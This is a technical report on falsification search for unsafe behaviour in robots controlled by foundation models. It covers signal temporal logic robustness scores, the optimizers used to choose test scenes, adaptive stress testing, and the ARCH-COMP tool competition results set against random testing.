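# Falsification search for finding unsafe behaviour in robots run by foundation models

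## Robots run by foundation models and how their failures are sought

Falsification tests a machine by searching for conditions that make it break a stated requirement. The tester runs the machine many times in simulation, scores each run by how close it came to a violation, and lets an optimizer pick the next test based on the scores so far. Control engineers developed the method for systems such as car engines and aircraft. Since 2025, researchers have tried it, along with several related methods, on robots controlled by a foundation model, which is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

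Robots run by foundation models are harder to test than an engine controller, which has one job, because a household robot, for example, takes instructions in ordinary language. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating Generalist Robots with Situation Calculus and STL Falsification* that each new task has its own suitable surroundings and its own standard of correctness. They argue that even driverless cars are simpler in this respect, because their operating conditions are well defined and the criteria on every trip are to reach the destination and avoid collisions.

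### Planners and vision-language-action models

Engineers use foundation models to control robots in two main ways. One is to use a language model, now usually one that also takes images, as a planner. The engineers supply a fixed set of skills, such as opening a door, putting one object into another or turning on an appliance, each with its own control program. Given an instruction and a view of the scene, the model chooses which skills to use and in what order, but it never sets joint angles. Its mistakes are therefore mostly in the choice or order of skills, such as closing the microwave before the plate is inside, though a skill can also fail when the plan is correct.

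In the other design, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements directly, without choosing from a menu of skills. An early example is π0, from Physical Intelligence. According to *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026), π0's movement generator is built on a vision-language model that already has general knowledge from internet data. A newer variant, the world-action model, predicts video frames along with the movements. Roboticists call the controller under test a policy. The term covers anything that maps a robot's observations to its actions, including planners and VLAs.

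Several of the leading systems of late 2026 combine the designs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's newest VLA on 10 November. The VLA handles motor control, while an "embodied reasoning" model draws up the multi-step plans (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, product description). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) had presented a version of that planner in July. NVIDIA's GR00T, which Li and colleagues tested, controls humanoid robots.

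Physical Intelligence has since developed π0.7, which follows new commands and performs tasks absent from its training data, according to the company's *π0.7* (2026). In October the company opened its latest models to outside developers. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how a developer uploads data, fine-tunes a model on the company's machines and runs it over a hosted connection. The developer can observe the model's inputs and outputs but probably little else, so any test has to rely on those alone.

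General-purpose models are also being used to control robots. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot team found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write numerical robot actions itself and can also work alongside π0.5, a Physical Intelligence VLA. The pair succeeded on 48% of the gripper tasks that the team took from the RoboDojo benchmark, and on 38.7% of its mobile manipulation tasks. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a joint research team reported much higher figures, including 81.9% on RoboDojo, but it let Astra study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The team found that extra steps did not raise the success rate as easily on physical robots, because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

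### Task failure and unsafe behaviour

A robot with a 48% success rate fails more than half the time, but the rate doesn't show whether any of those failures would hurt someone. In this report, task failure means that the robot does not do what it was told, and unsafe behaviour means that it causes or risks physical harm to people or things. Either can occur without the other.

A small kitchen scene used by Li and colleagues, with some bread, a plate, a microwave and a table, can illustrate the difference between a task failure and unsafe behaviour. Suppose the robot is told to warm the bread. On one run, the gripper repeatedly closes on air until the time limit passes. The bread is still cold but nothing is damaged, so this is only a task failure. On another run, the robot puts the plate in the microwave, shuts the door and turns it on. The bread comes out warm, but a metal fork was lying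 on the plate. The robot has followed the instruction but risked a fire, and a checker that tests only whether the bread is warm will record a success.

A checker can detect the second run's violation only if someone has written down the rule it broke. Li and colleagues' model of the kitchen includes one such rule, which allows the robot to turn on the microwave only if everything inside it is suitable for heating. Most side effects have no such rule. The joint team testing GPT-6 Astra noticed that the model concentrated on the current step and could lose track of other changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. A checker that tests only the final goal would miss the open refrigerator, and it would also miss a more dangerous side effect such as an unattended stove.

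Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, describe a related distinction from formal specification. "Safety" requirements hold by default until something breaks them, while "liveness" requirements remain unmet until the system achieves something. "Never touch the person" is a safety requirement, and "get the bread into the microwave" is a liveness requirement. The two types match harm and task failure only loosely, since "never let the bread leave the plate" has the form of a safety requirement but does not protect anyone.

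A falsifier searches for violations of whichever requirement the tester gives it. Li and colleagues derived theirs from the instruction given to the robot, as a sequence of sub-tasks to complete within time limits. Their counterexamples, the test cases in which the robot broke the requirement, are therefore runs in which GR00T failed to complete its task. Such a run may also have been dangerous, but the search did not test for danger.

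### From fixed test suites to guided search

Researchers usually measure a robot policy with a curated benchmark, a fixed suite of tasks and scenes chosen by people. Every model faces the same suite, so the results are easy to compare. However, the suite contains only situations that its designers thought of, and it does not adapt to the weaknesses of the model being tested.

Uniform random testing uses randomly drawn scenes instead of ones picked by designers. The tester defines a search space, which is the set of scene settings, inputs or instructions that tests may come from, and draws from it evenly, regardless of earlier results. This takes little work to set up and gives an unbiased estimate of how often the policy fails across the space. But if only one scene in ten thousand leads to a collision, the tester should expect to need about ten thousand runs to find one.

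Falsification searches the same space but uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Suppose a robot has to put a plate in a microwave while a person stands at the counter, and its gripper must always stay at least 10 cm from the person's hand. The tester decides what may vary, for example the position of the plate, the position of the hand and the brightness of the lamp. The optimizer picks a first scene, often at random. The simulator produces camera images of the scene, the policy outputs movements based on them, and the simulator computes the effects of those movements and produces new images. This loop repeats until the task is done or time runs out, and one complete run is called a rollout.

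A program then scores the rollout. If the gripper never came closer to the hand than 25 cm, for example, the margin is 15 cm. The optimizer next tries a scene with the hand nearer the microwave door, and the closest approach falls to 14 cm. A pass-or-fail test would treat the two runs as equal, because the robot met the requirement both times, but the smaller margin guides the optimizer towards more scenes with the hand near the door. In one of them the gripper passes 7 cm from the hand. The margin is now below zero, so the tester has a counterexample, a specific scene that an engineer can run again and examine.

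The search can stop there or go on collecting failures until it has used up its simulation budget, the number of rollouts it may run. This budget is the main constraint. Elimelech and colleagues measure a falsification method by the simulation effort it needs to find a counterexample, because realistic simulations take a lot of computation. Large models add to that computation. The joint team found that with GPT-6 Astra even simple tasks took far more computation and time than commercial use would allow, and a tester has to repeat this for every rollout.

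### Why proof does not reach these models

A search that finds no unsafe behaviour does not show that the robot is safe. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that every possible run satisfies the requirement. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to obtain such proofs for learned robot controllers and explains why safety assessment still has to rely on testing.

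Much of the recent work uses reachability analysis. The analyst starts with the set of all states the robot might begin in and computes a larger set that is certain to contain every state it could be in a moment later. Repeating this step carries the set forward in time. If the set never includes an unsafe state, the proof is complete. If it does include one, the danger may be real, or it may come from the small overestimates made at each step, which compound.

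Elimelech and colleagues note that reachability is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine for every system whether it can reach a given state. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues make the same point about verification in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, even for simple hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with abrupt switches. Researchers have still produced proofs about particular systems. But the methods that carry sets of states forward need a highly accurate and deterministic model of the robot and its surroundings, and Manganaris and colleagues found successes mostly in small simulated settings, with systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. For a VLA, the model would also have to describe how a cluttered kitchen turns into camera pixels.

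The size of the problem is another obstacle to proof. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a family of methods, traditionally uses a grid covering every combination of values of the state variables, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A single arm with seven joints has fourteen variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With ten grid values per variable, the grid has a hundred trillion points, and including a plate or a person would add more variables. Newer versions replace the grid with a neural network that approximates the solution, which scales better but loses some of the certainty of a proof.

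The policy itself is also hard to verify. Many current verification tools accept only simple layered networks of shallow or moderate depth. Leading robot policies use transformers, the architecture behind language models, and diffusion models, which produce a movement by gradually refining random noise. Manganaris and colleagues describe these as often opaque to today's analyzers, although there have been first attempts to verify them. Li and colleagues go further and call it infeasible to model the controllers of generalist robots fully.

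Falsification avoids most of this because it treats the policy as a black box. It needs a simulator, a requirement that a program can check, and permission to run the policy. Run-time monitoring, in which a program watches the robot at work and halts it when something looks wrong, needs similarly little and has worked on real robot arms. But a monitor works only while the robot is operating, and a developer deciding whether to release a robot needs evidence before then.

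### From engine control to robots

Carmakers also wanted to prove more than they could. Deshmukh and colleagues, three engineers at Toyota and a researcher at the French laboratory Verimag, describe how designers of embedded controllers used to test a simulated engine or powertrain. The designers chose input signals from experience, ran a limited number of simulations and inspected the outputs by eye.

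Falsification automated both halves of that routine. Designers wrote the requirement in a form that a machine could check, and an optimizer chose the inputs. The optimizer needed a finer measure than pass or fail, so Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas defined a score for how strongly a run satisfies or breaks a formula in one formal language of timed requirements. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler did the same for another, signal temporal logic (STL). Tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach then applied a range of standard optimizers to these scores. Deshmukh and colleagues added another tool, SITAR, which lists the inputs it has already tried so that it doesn't repeat them. They used it to find violations in an early prototype of an industrial-sized powertrain controller.

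In such systems the input is a few numbers that vary over time. Elimelech and colleagues cite the position of the car ahead for a cruise controller and the blood glucose level for an insulin pump as typical cases from the literature. A tester can set such numbers freely, but not the camera stream of a moving robot, because what the camera records depends on what the robot has just done. Elimelech and colleagues therefore propose that the tester choose the environment and let the simulator generate the images, as in the microwave example above. They tried this on a simulated car that used a neural network to steer around obstacles. A year later Li and colleagues applied falsification to GR00T.

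The first measure of whether guided search is worth using on such robots is how many failures it finds per rollout, compared with random scenes or a curated benchmark. Elimelech and colleagues observe that counterexamples are especially hard to find when the controller is well trained, so guidance ought to help there. Search has less room to improve on random testing when a policy succeeds on only 48% of its tasks. Tests drawn at random from those tasks would produce a task failure about every second rollout, and no search can do much better than twice that rate.

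The count is also of little use if fifty counterexamples are all the same dropped cup, so the variety of the failures matters as much as their number. Their relevance to safety matters equally, because a search that finds many missed grasps may help an engineer improve the robot without showing whether it is likely to injure someone standing next to it.

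## How a graded score turns the search for failures into optimization

Unlike random testing, a guided search uses a single numerical score from each rollout to choose the next scene. The optimizer has little other information, so how the tester calculates the score largely determines whether the search can find failures in fewer runs than random testing.

### Signal temporal logic and its score

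Testers of control systems often write their requirements in signal temporal logic (STL). A signal is any quantity that the simulator records over time, such as the distance between a gripper and a hand. The simplest STL formula, a predicate, compares a signal with a limit. Larger formulas combine or modify predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and specify when they must hold with "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can be restricted to a time interval.

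*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the usual rules for scoring a run against a formula. The calculation starts with the margin of each predicate and works outwards to the whole formula.

| Formula | Requirement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x > c | The quantity x exceeds the limit c | x − c |
| not A | A does not hold | The score of A with its sign reversed |
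| A and B | Both hold | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | At least one holds | The larger of the two scores |
| always A | A holds at every moment in the interval | The lowest score of A in the interval |
| eventually A | A holds at some moment in the interval | The highest score of A in the interval |
| A until B | B holds at some moment in the interval, and A holds at every moment before it | For each moment, the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score before then; the highest of these values counts |

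The minimum and maximum follow from what it takes to break each formula. A run breaks "A and B" by breaking either part, so the smaller margin counts. It has to break both parts to break "A or B", so the larger margin counts. "Always" amounts to joining the requirements at every moment with "and", while "eventually" joins them with "or". "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so it follows the rule for "or".

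A positive score means the run met the requirement, a negative score means the run violated it, and a score of exactly zero doesn't settle which. The size of the score measures the margin, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't. Fainekos (2023), in *Testing “it” in an open world assumption*, scores two signals on the rule that a signal which drops to −10 must climb to 10 within two units of time. Both signals pass, but one scores 5 and the other only 0.5, so a small disturbance could make the second one fail. Some versions of the score measure time instead of distance, for example how long before a deadline the required event happens.

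### A worked example

Suppose a robot carries a cup across a counter where a person's hand is resting, and its gripper must always stay more than 0.10 m from the hand. The simulator samples the distance once a second and records 0.42, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.19 m. Subtracting the limit gives margins of 0.32, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.09 m. Because the requirement must always hold, the score is the lowest margin, 0.03 m.

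The tester moves the cup's starting position 5 cm towards the hand and runs the policy again. This time the distances are 0.40, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.16 m, and the lowest margin is −0.03. The robot has broken the requirement, so the new cup position is a counterexample.

In Deshmukh and colleagues' formulation, the optimizer minimizes the score over all inputs in the search space, and any input with a negative score counts as a success. This is easier than ordinary optimization because the search doesn't have to find the lowest score. It can stop at −0.03 even if another cup position would lead to a direct hit on the hand, although a tester who cares about how severe the failures are may want it to continue.

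Task failures can be scored the same way. Suppose the cup must at some point come within 0.05 m of the centre of a tray, and its distances from the centre are 0.60, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.07 m. The margins are −0.55, −0.26, −0.07 and −0.02 m. "Eventually" takes the highest margin, so the score is −0.02 and the robot has missed its goal by 2 cm.

The two kinds of requirement differ in how early a run can end. Once the gripper has come within 0.10 m of the hand, the requirement is violated whatever happens later, so the simulator can stop. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues, 2018) uses bounds on the final score to cut runs short in this way. But a rollout that might still reach the tray has to continue until the deadline.

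Sampling also introduces error. If the gripper swings past the hand between two samples, the recorded distances may all be safe. The tool FalCAuN ignores some of what happens between its sampling points. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, on an annual competition between falsification tools, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why an independent checker could not confirm some of the violations FalCAuN reported. A tester of a fast robot arm needs a short sampling interval to reduce this error.

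### How one requirement can hide another

Real robots have to meet several requirements at once. Suppose the tester adds a rule that the gripper must never press on anything with more than 20 newtons of force. In the first run above, the force peaked at 9 N, a margin of 11. The combined score is the smaller of 0.03 and 11, which is 0.03.

In another scene the distances are the same but the force peaks at 19.9 N. The force margin has shrunk from 11 to 0.1, so the robot has almost broken the force limit, but the combined score is still 0.03 and the optimizer treats the two scenes as equally good. The choice of units causes the problem. If the tester measures distance in millimetres, the margins in the first scene are 30 and 11, and the force margin determines the score instead of the distance margin.

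Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Their example is a car that must go faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The score is the larger of an engine margin, which can reach thousands, and a speed margin in the tens, so one signal can completely mask the other. Zhang and colleagues say most requirements in industry have this "if A, then B" form. Robots need such rules too, for example "if a hand is within half a metre, move slower than 0.25 m per second".

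The obvious remedy is to normalize each margin by dividing it by a typical size for that quantity. Dividing by the limits turns the margins of 0.03 m and 11 N into 0.3 and 0.55, and the scene with a force of 19.9 N now scores 0.005, so the optimizer will move towards it. But margins of similar size are not always equally easy to reduce. Suppose the gripper's motors can't exert more than 19.5 N and routinely reach that force when they lift the cup. No scene can then break the force limit, but the normalized force margin is 0.025 in every run, so the distance to the hand affects the score only when its margin is below 2.5 mm.

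Another remedy replaces the minimum with a formula to which every part contributes. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) tests one such "additive semantics". When two requirements with margins x and y both hold, their combined score is 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for electrical resistors in parallel. When both fail, the sizes of the two violations add up. When only one fails, only that violation counts.

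The additive score also reflects near misses that don't change the minimum. In the first run of the cup example, the four distance margins give an additive score of about 0.018. If the second margin drops from 0.15 to 0.04, the robot has come close to the hand twice instead of once. The minimum is still 0.03, but the additive score falls to about 0.014.

The additive score can mislead the search when a run comes very near to a violation after an unusually safe opening stretch, as Lidén Eddeland and colleagues describe. The safe stretch raises that run's score above the score of a less dangerous run, so the search favours the less dangerous one. The formula also does not solve the problem of combining quantities on different scales. With a distance margin of 0.03 m, a rise in force from 9 to 19 N lowers the combined score by less than 3%.

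In their experiments, the better score depended on the requirement. One requirement for a simulated car combined five conditions on which gear it was in at different times. The search found a violation in 15 of 20 attempts with the additive score and in 4 with the minimum. For an electronic signal converter with a wide range of inputs, it succeeded in all 20 attempts with the minimum and in 12 with the additive score. One of the converter's conditions was by far the easiest to break, and the additive score diluted information about it with information about the others.

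A third group of remedies avoids comparing the margins. Zhang and colleagues treat the parts of a formula like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Their program picks one part, runs an ordinary search on it for a while, and records how far the score fell relative to its earlier values. It then gives more runs to the parts where it is making progress. Changing the units had almost no effect on the results, and the method also did better than the established tool Breach on benchmarks where scale caused little trouble. However, it handles only formulas with two parts.

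QB-robustness, which the tool ForeSee uses, extends the idea to larger formulas. Khandait and colleagues describe it as a score that combines a numerical margin with true-or-false checks. In the cup example, one version would measure the distance to the hand in metres and check only whether the force limit held, and another would do the reverse. ForeSee uses a tree search to decide which parts of the formula to measure. For two rules joined by "and", a tester could get a similar benefit by running a separate search for each rule, but would have to split the simulation budget in advance.

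### How optimizers choose the next scene

Simulated annealing keeps one current scene and repeatedly tries a small change to it. If the change lowers the score, the optimizer accepts it. If the change raises the score by an amount d, the optimizer accepts it with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a temperature that falls during the search. Suppose the current cup position scores 0.03 and a neighbouring one scores 0.05. At a temperature of 0.02, the optimizer moves to the worse position 37% of the time, and at 0.005 only about 2% of the time. Accepting worse scenes early in the search helps the optimizer leave a local minimum, a scene that scores lower than its neighbours but is still safe. Deshmukh and colleagues' tool SITAR also accepts a worse neighbour with a small probability, and it restarts from a random input when progress stalls.

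CMA-ES tests a group of scenes in each generation. It might draw ten cup positions from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the middle of the counter, run a rollout for each, and rank them by score. The centre then moves towards the best-ranked positions, and the distribution stretches in the directions where they lay. If the dangerous positions lie along a diagonal, the round cloud of samples stretches into a diagonal ellipse within a few generations. The method uses only the ranking, so multiplying every score by a thousand changes nothing, but the scale problem remains because it affects the ranking itself. CMA-ES is the only optimizer ForeSee offers, because its developers found that it outperformed the others.

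Bayesian optimization uses more computation to choose each scene so that it needs fewer rollouts. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untested scene, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. A common rule is to test the scene with the lowest plausible score, for example the prediction minus two standard deviations. A scene with a prediction of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a lowest plausible score of 0.02. A scene in a less explored area, with a prediction of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.06, has a lowest plausible score of −0.03, so the optimizer tests that scene first.

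The accuracy of the predictions depends on the model's assumptions, mainly that similar scenes have similar scores. Elimelech and colleagues observe that users often choose these assumptions to make computation easier rather than from knowledge of the system. Performance can drop sharply when a requirement has several parts, because switching from one part to another can make the score less smooth.

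A Gaussian process is one example of a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts the outcome of a slow simulation. ARIsTEO, one of the tools that Khandait and colleagues describe, targets systems for which a single simulation takes hours. It trains a surrogate on a few real runs, searches the surrogate for failures, and then checks each predicted failure in the real simulator. If the failure is spurious, ARIsTEO uses the result to refine the surrogate and searches again.

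FlexiFal trains a decision tree to predict the score from the input. It then selects a branch whose predicted score is negative, or the one nearest to zero, and generates new tests that meet the conditions along that branch. For a robot, those conditions might be "cup less than 15 cm from the hand and lamp below 30% brightness", which an engineer could also use as a first description of the failure.

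GLLMPro, a new entry in the 2026 competition, uses a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, as the optimizer. It gives the model the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier tests, and asks for up to eight new candidates. It discards duplicates and invalid proposals, then simulates the rest. The model can draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that braking slows a car, which the other optimizers have to discover through trial runs.

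A robot's search space includes discrete choices, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with engine controllers. Elimelech and colleagues point out that the usual optimizers assume continuous ranges and don't natively handle such choices. The position of a cup is continuous, but there is no meaningful halfway point between a cup and a knife. Evolutionary algorithms, which combine and mutate the best test cases so far, can handle discrete choices more easily.

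No optimizer is best for every problem. Ernst and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that a powerful general-purpose optimizer may do worse than a simple one that fits the problem. Their method builds an input piece by piece in time order, because a failure late in a run often depends on what happened early on. It also tries coarse inputs before finer ones.

### Adaptive stress testing

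Most of the searches above choose a complete test before the run begins. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, can instead choose disturbances during the run. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses it to look for the most likely failure rather than the one with the lowest score.

An adversary with enough freedom can nearly always cause a failure. Another driver can swerve into a car's lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash, and a simulated person in a kitchen could thrust a hand into the robot's gripper. Testers learn little about the policy from such failures. The tester therefore assigns a probability to each possible disturbance, and the search favours failures that need only likely ones.

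The reward has a part for each of these aims. At every time step, the program receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the run ends in a failure, it also receives a fixed bonus. If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. This penalty works like the margin in STL. Lee and colleagues note that the method also works with a large fixed penalty instead of the miss distance, but that a suitable miss distance can greatly speed up the search.

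Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. Suppose that in one failing run the person's hand makes a single lunge with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In another, it drifts into the gripper's path in three ordinary movements, each with a probability of 1 in 10, for a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. The logarithms are about −9.2 for the lunge and −6.9 for the drift, so the program ranks the drift higher if everything else is equal.

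Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They received the software as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so the search could not save a promising situation and return to it directly. They instead controlled the simulator's random number generator. Each action in the search is a seed, a number that fixes the next random draw. Repeating a sequence of seeds reproduces the same run exactly.

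Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of seed sequences. At each branching point, it chooses a branch by adding its average reward to a bonus for branches it has rarely tried, and it occasionally adds a new seed. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it completes the run with random seeds and uses the result to update the averages along the path. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driverless cars and tried deep reinforcement learning in place of the tree search. The neural network found failures that were more likely to occur, and it found them more efficiently than the tree search did.

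Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and searches for situations where only one fails. A developer could use it to check whether an update to a robot policy has introduced new dangers.

The method's usefulness for robots depends on the probabilities, which the tester has to take from data or expert judgement. Lee and colleagues' reward also gives every failure the same bonus, whether it is a light touch or a hard blow to the hand. Fainekos suggests another way to exclude unavoidable accidents, by writing exceptions into the requirement. "Never crash" is too simple for a car, and the tester needs to add an "unless" clause for crashes that are not the car's fault.

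### When guided search should beat random testing

Suppose a fraction p of the search space leads to failure. Every uniform random draw then has the same probability p of finding a failure. The first failure comes on run n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p, and finding it takes 1/p runs on average.

| Share of scenes that fail | Average runs to the first failure | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one |
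|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 |

If each rollout takes three minutes, an average wait of 10,000 runs is 500 hours of simulation. The formula does not include the number of settings in a scene, so adding wall colour to the search space does not slow random testing if colour has no effect on failures. It may slow an optimizer that has to learn that colour is irrelevant.

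A guided search needs some initial runs before its guidance helps, and when failures are common, random testing will usually find one within that many runs. One Bayesian method in the competition, ConBO-LS, starts with 100 sampled points. If 1% of the space fails, 100 random draws have a 63% chance of including a failure. For a tester who wants many failures, a guided search can find at most 1/p times as many as random testing does on average in the same number of runs, where p is the probability that a random run fails. If a policy fails half the time, that limit is twice as many.

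A system can have both common and rare failures. Khandait and colleagues report that random testing made a simulated car exceed a limit on engine speed after 7.6 runs on average, but never made it exceed a limit on road speed in ten trials of 1,500 runs each.

Guidance is worth having when p is small, but the score can provide it only if it tends to fall as the search approaches the failing region. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested this by repeating their searches with a score that had only two values, 100 if the requirement held and −100 if it did not. One requirement was that the engine reach 2,000 revolutions per minute at some point within 40 seconds. The search found a violation in 14 of 20 attempts with the standard score, in all 20 with the additive score, and in none with the two-valued score. Each attempt could use up to 1,000 simulations.

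The advantage disappeared when the requirement was that the car stay out of fourth gear for the first 4.5 seconds. The search succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts with the standard score, 10 with the additive score and 11 with the two-valued score. Engine speed changes gradually, so a score based on it reflects how close the car came to a violation, but a score based on gear is the same however close the car came to shifting.

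A misleading score can be worse than none. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues built a simple system with two inputs between 0 and 1 that fails only when both exceed a threshold. Everywhere else, the score falls as the inputs get smaller, so minimizing it moves the search away from the failures. With a threshold of 0.9, which leaves 1% of the space failing, searches using the standard and additive scores each found a failure in 3 of 20 attempts. The search using the two-valued score succeeded in all 20, after 373 simulations on average. Uniform random draws would need only about 100, so even this search was probably slower than random testing. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues conclude that falsification had no benefit over random testing for some requirements, and they urge other researchers to include random testing as a baseline.

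### Why robot policies can defeat the score

Many natural requirements for robots, such as "the cup is on the tray" and "the microwave door is closed", are either true or false, like the gear example. A tester can replace the cup requirement with the distance between cup and tray, which gives the optimizer something to reduce. This score can still be flat over large areas. If the policy fails to recognize the cup and the arm stays where it is, moving the cup a little doesn't change the run. Deshmukh and colleagues describe such landscapes as plateaus with narrow valleys. On a plateau, an optimizer has no better information than random testing.

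A tester who understands the system can sometimes write a second score that guides the search where the STL score is flat. The tool ATheNA uses a weighted average of the two. For the competition, its developers designed the second scores by reverse-engineering each simulated system. That is much harder with a vision-language-action model, because nobody can tell from its weights which scenes will make it fail.

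The score can also jump after a small change in the scene. A shift of one millimetre can determine whether a gripper holds a cup or drops it, and a slight change in lighting may lead a policy to reach for a different object. The scores of neighbouring scenes are then only weakly related, and a Gaussian process that assumes smoothness will make confident but wrong predictions. Methods that rank a group of scenes, such as CMA-ES, depend less on the exact slope of the score, but they still need low-scoring scenes to lie near each other.

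Randomness in the policy makes the score hard to optimize, even when the average score changes smoothly from scene to scene. Diffusion-based policies start each movement from random noise, so two rollouts in the same scene can end differently. Suppose one cup position has an average score of 0.05 and another has 0.03, and single rollouts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.04. A tester who runs one rollout at each position will often rank them in the wrong order. For the difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the tester needs about 32 rollouts at each position, or 64 for one comparison.

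Fixing the random seeds, as Lee and colleagues did, makes each run repeatable, but it requires control over every source of randomness, which the tester may not have if the policy runs on a company's servers. A counterexample found with a fixed seed can also depend on one unlucky draw, and an optimizer tends to select such draws because it picks out the lowest scores found. The tester should rerun each counterexample with new seeds and record how often it fails, because a scene that fails in one run out of fifty and a scene that fails every time need different responses.

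Even a score that works well can lead to a narrow set of results. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that a falsifier often settles on one failure, such as the most likely or the worst, without exploring others. In the cup example, an optimizer that has found one dangerous position will keep testing nearby positions, where scores are also low. To find out whether the robot also mishandles knives, the tester has to restart the search elsewhere or reward it for finding new kinds of failure.

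## What tool competitions on simulated control systems found

In theory, a guided search beats random testing when failures are rare and the score falls as the search approaches them. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, gives some evidence of how often guided search does better in practice. Its falsification category began in 2017 and now lists results for uniform random testing next to those of the competing tools. The systems are much simpler than a robot run by a foundation model, but the competition has run many tools against the same requirements under similar rules.

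### How the competition works

Khandait and colleagues report that eight tools took part in 2026: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. They searched for failures in simulated machines, including a car's automatic transmission, an engine's fuel controller, a line of five cars, a pacemaker and an F-16 fighter with a system meant to keep it from hitting the ground. Two of the systems use neural networks as controllers, one to hold a magnet in the air and the other to regulate the pressure in a steam condenser. The organizers also included five artificial systems generated by a program as new problems.

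A tool may run up to 1,500 simulations to break a requirement. Each team repeats the search ten times, because most of the tools make random choices. The competition has a free version, in which each team decides what shape the input signals can take, and a constrained version, in which the organizers fix the shape, for example a throttle that can change only every five seconds. The constrained version has 29 requirements and makes the tools easier to compare, so the counts below come from it unless stated otherwise. The F-16 appears only in the free version's results, because its inputs are just three starting angles. Four tools made it hit the ground in all ten trials, taking an average of 46 to 389 simulations depending on the tool.

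Teams run their tools on their own computers and submit the inputs that caused each violation. The organizers then run these inputs through an independent checker, which tests whether they were within the permitted range and whether they broke the requirement. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) introduced this step in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* and found configuration errors and discrepancies between computations. In 2026 the checker rejected some fuel-control tests because the file format had rounded the throttle up from just below the limit to exactly 61.2 degrees, which the rules don't allow.

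### Guided search against random testing

The organizers have random-testing results for 22 of the 29 requirements. Random testing found violations of 15 of them in all ten trials, and for nine of those it needed fewer than 50 simulations on average. It found violations of three others in six to eight trials, and never found any for the remaining four. On most of the requirements, then, a guided search could save simulations but could not find a failure that random testing would miss.

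Guided search often didn't save any simulations compared with random testing. Of the 15 requirements that random testing always broke, ATheNA needed more simulations on average for nine. FlexiFal attempted 13 of the 15 and needed more for 11. FlexiFal has to simulate a batch of tests before it can build its first decision tree, which probably explains why it took 75 simulations to break one gear requirement that random testing broke in 1.5.

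CRLFal, a new entry that uses reinforcement learning, did better. It attempted the 16 requirements for the transmission and the line of cars, and on 13 of them it either succeeded more often than random testing or needed fewer simulations. It chooses the input piece by piece during each simulation, and after each piece it receives a reward based on how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. Most of the other tools learn only from a score for the whole simulation, so CRLFal gets more feedback from each one.

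The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten for some of the tools, with the average number of simulations in the successful trials in brackets.

| Requirement | Random testing | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| AT2: engine stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) |
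| AT54: car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 (48) | 10 (31) | 10 (119) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| CC4: the last two cars regularly keep a gap of at least 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | No result |
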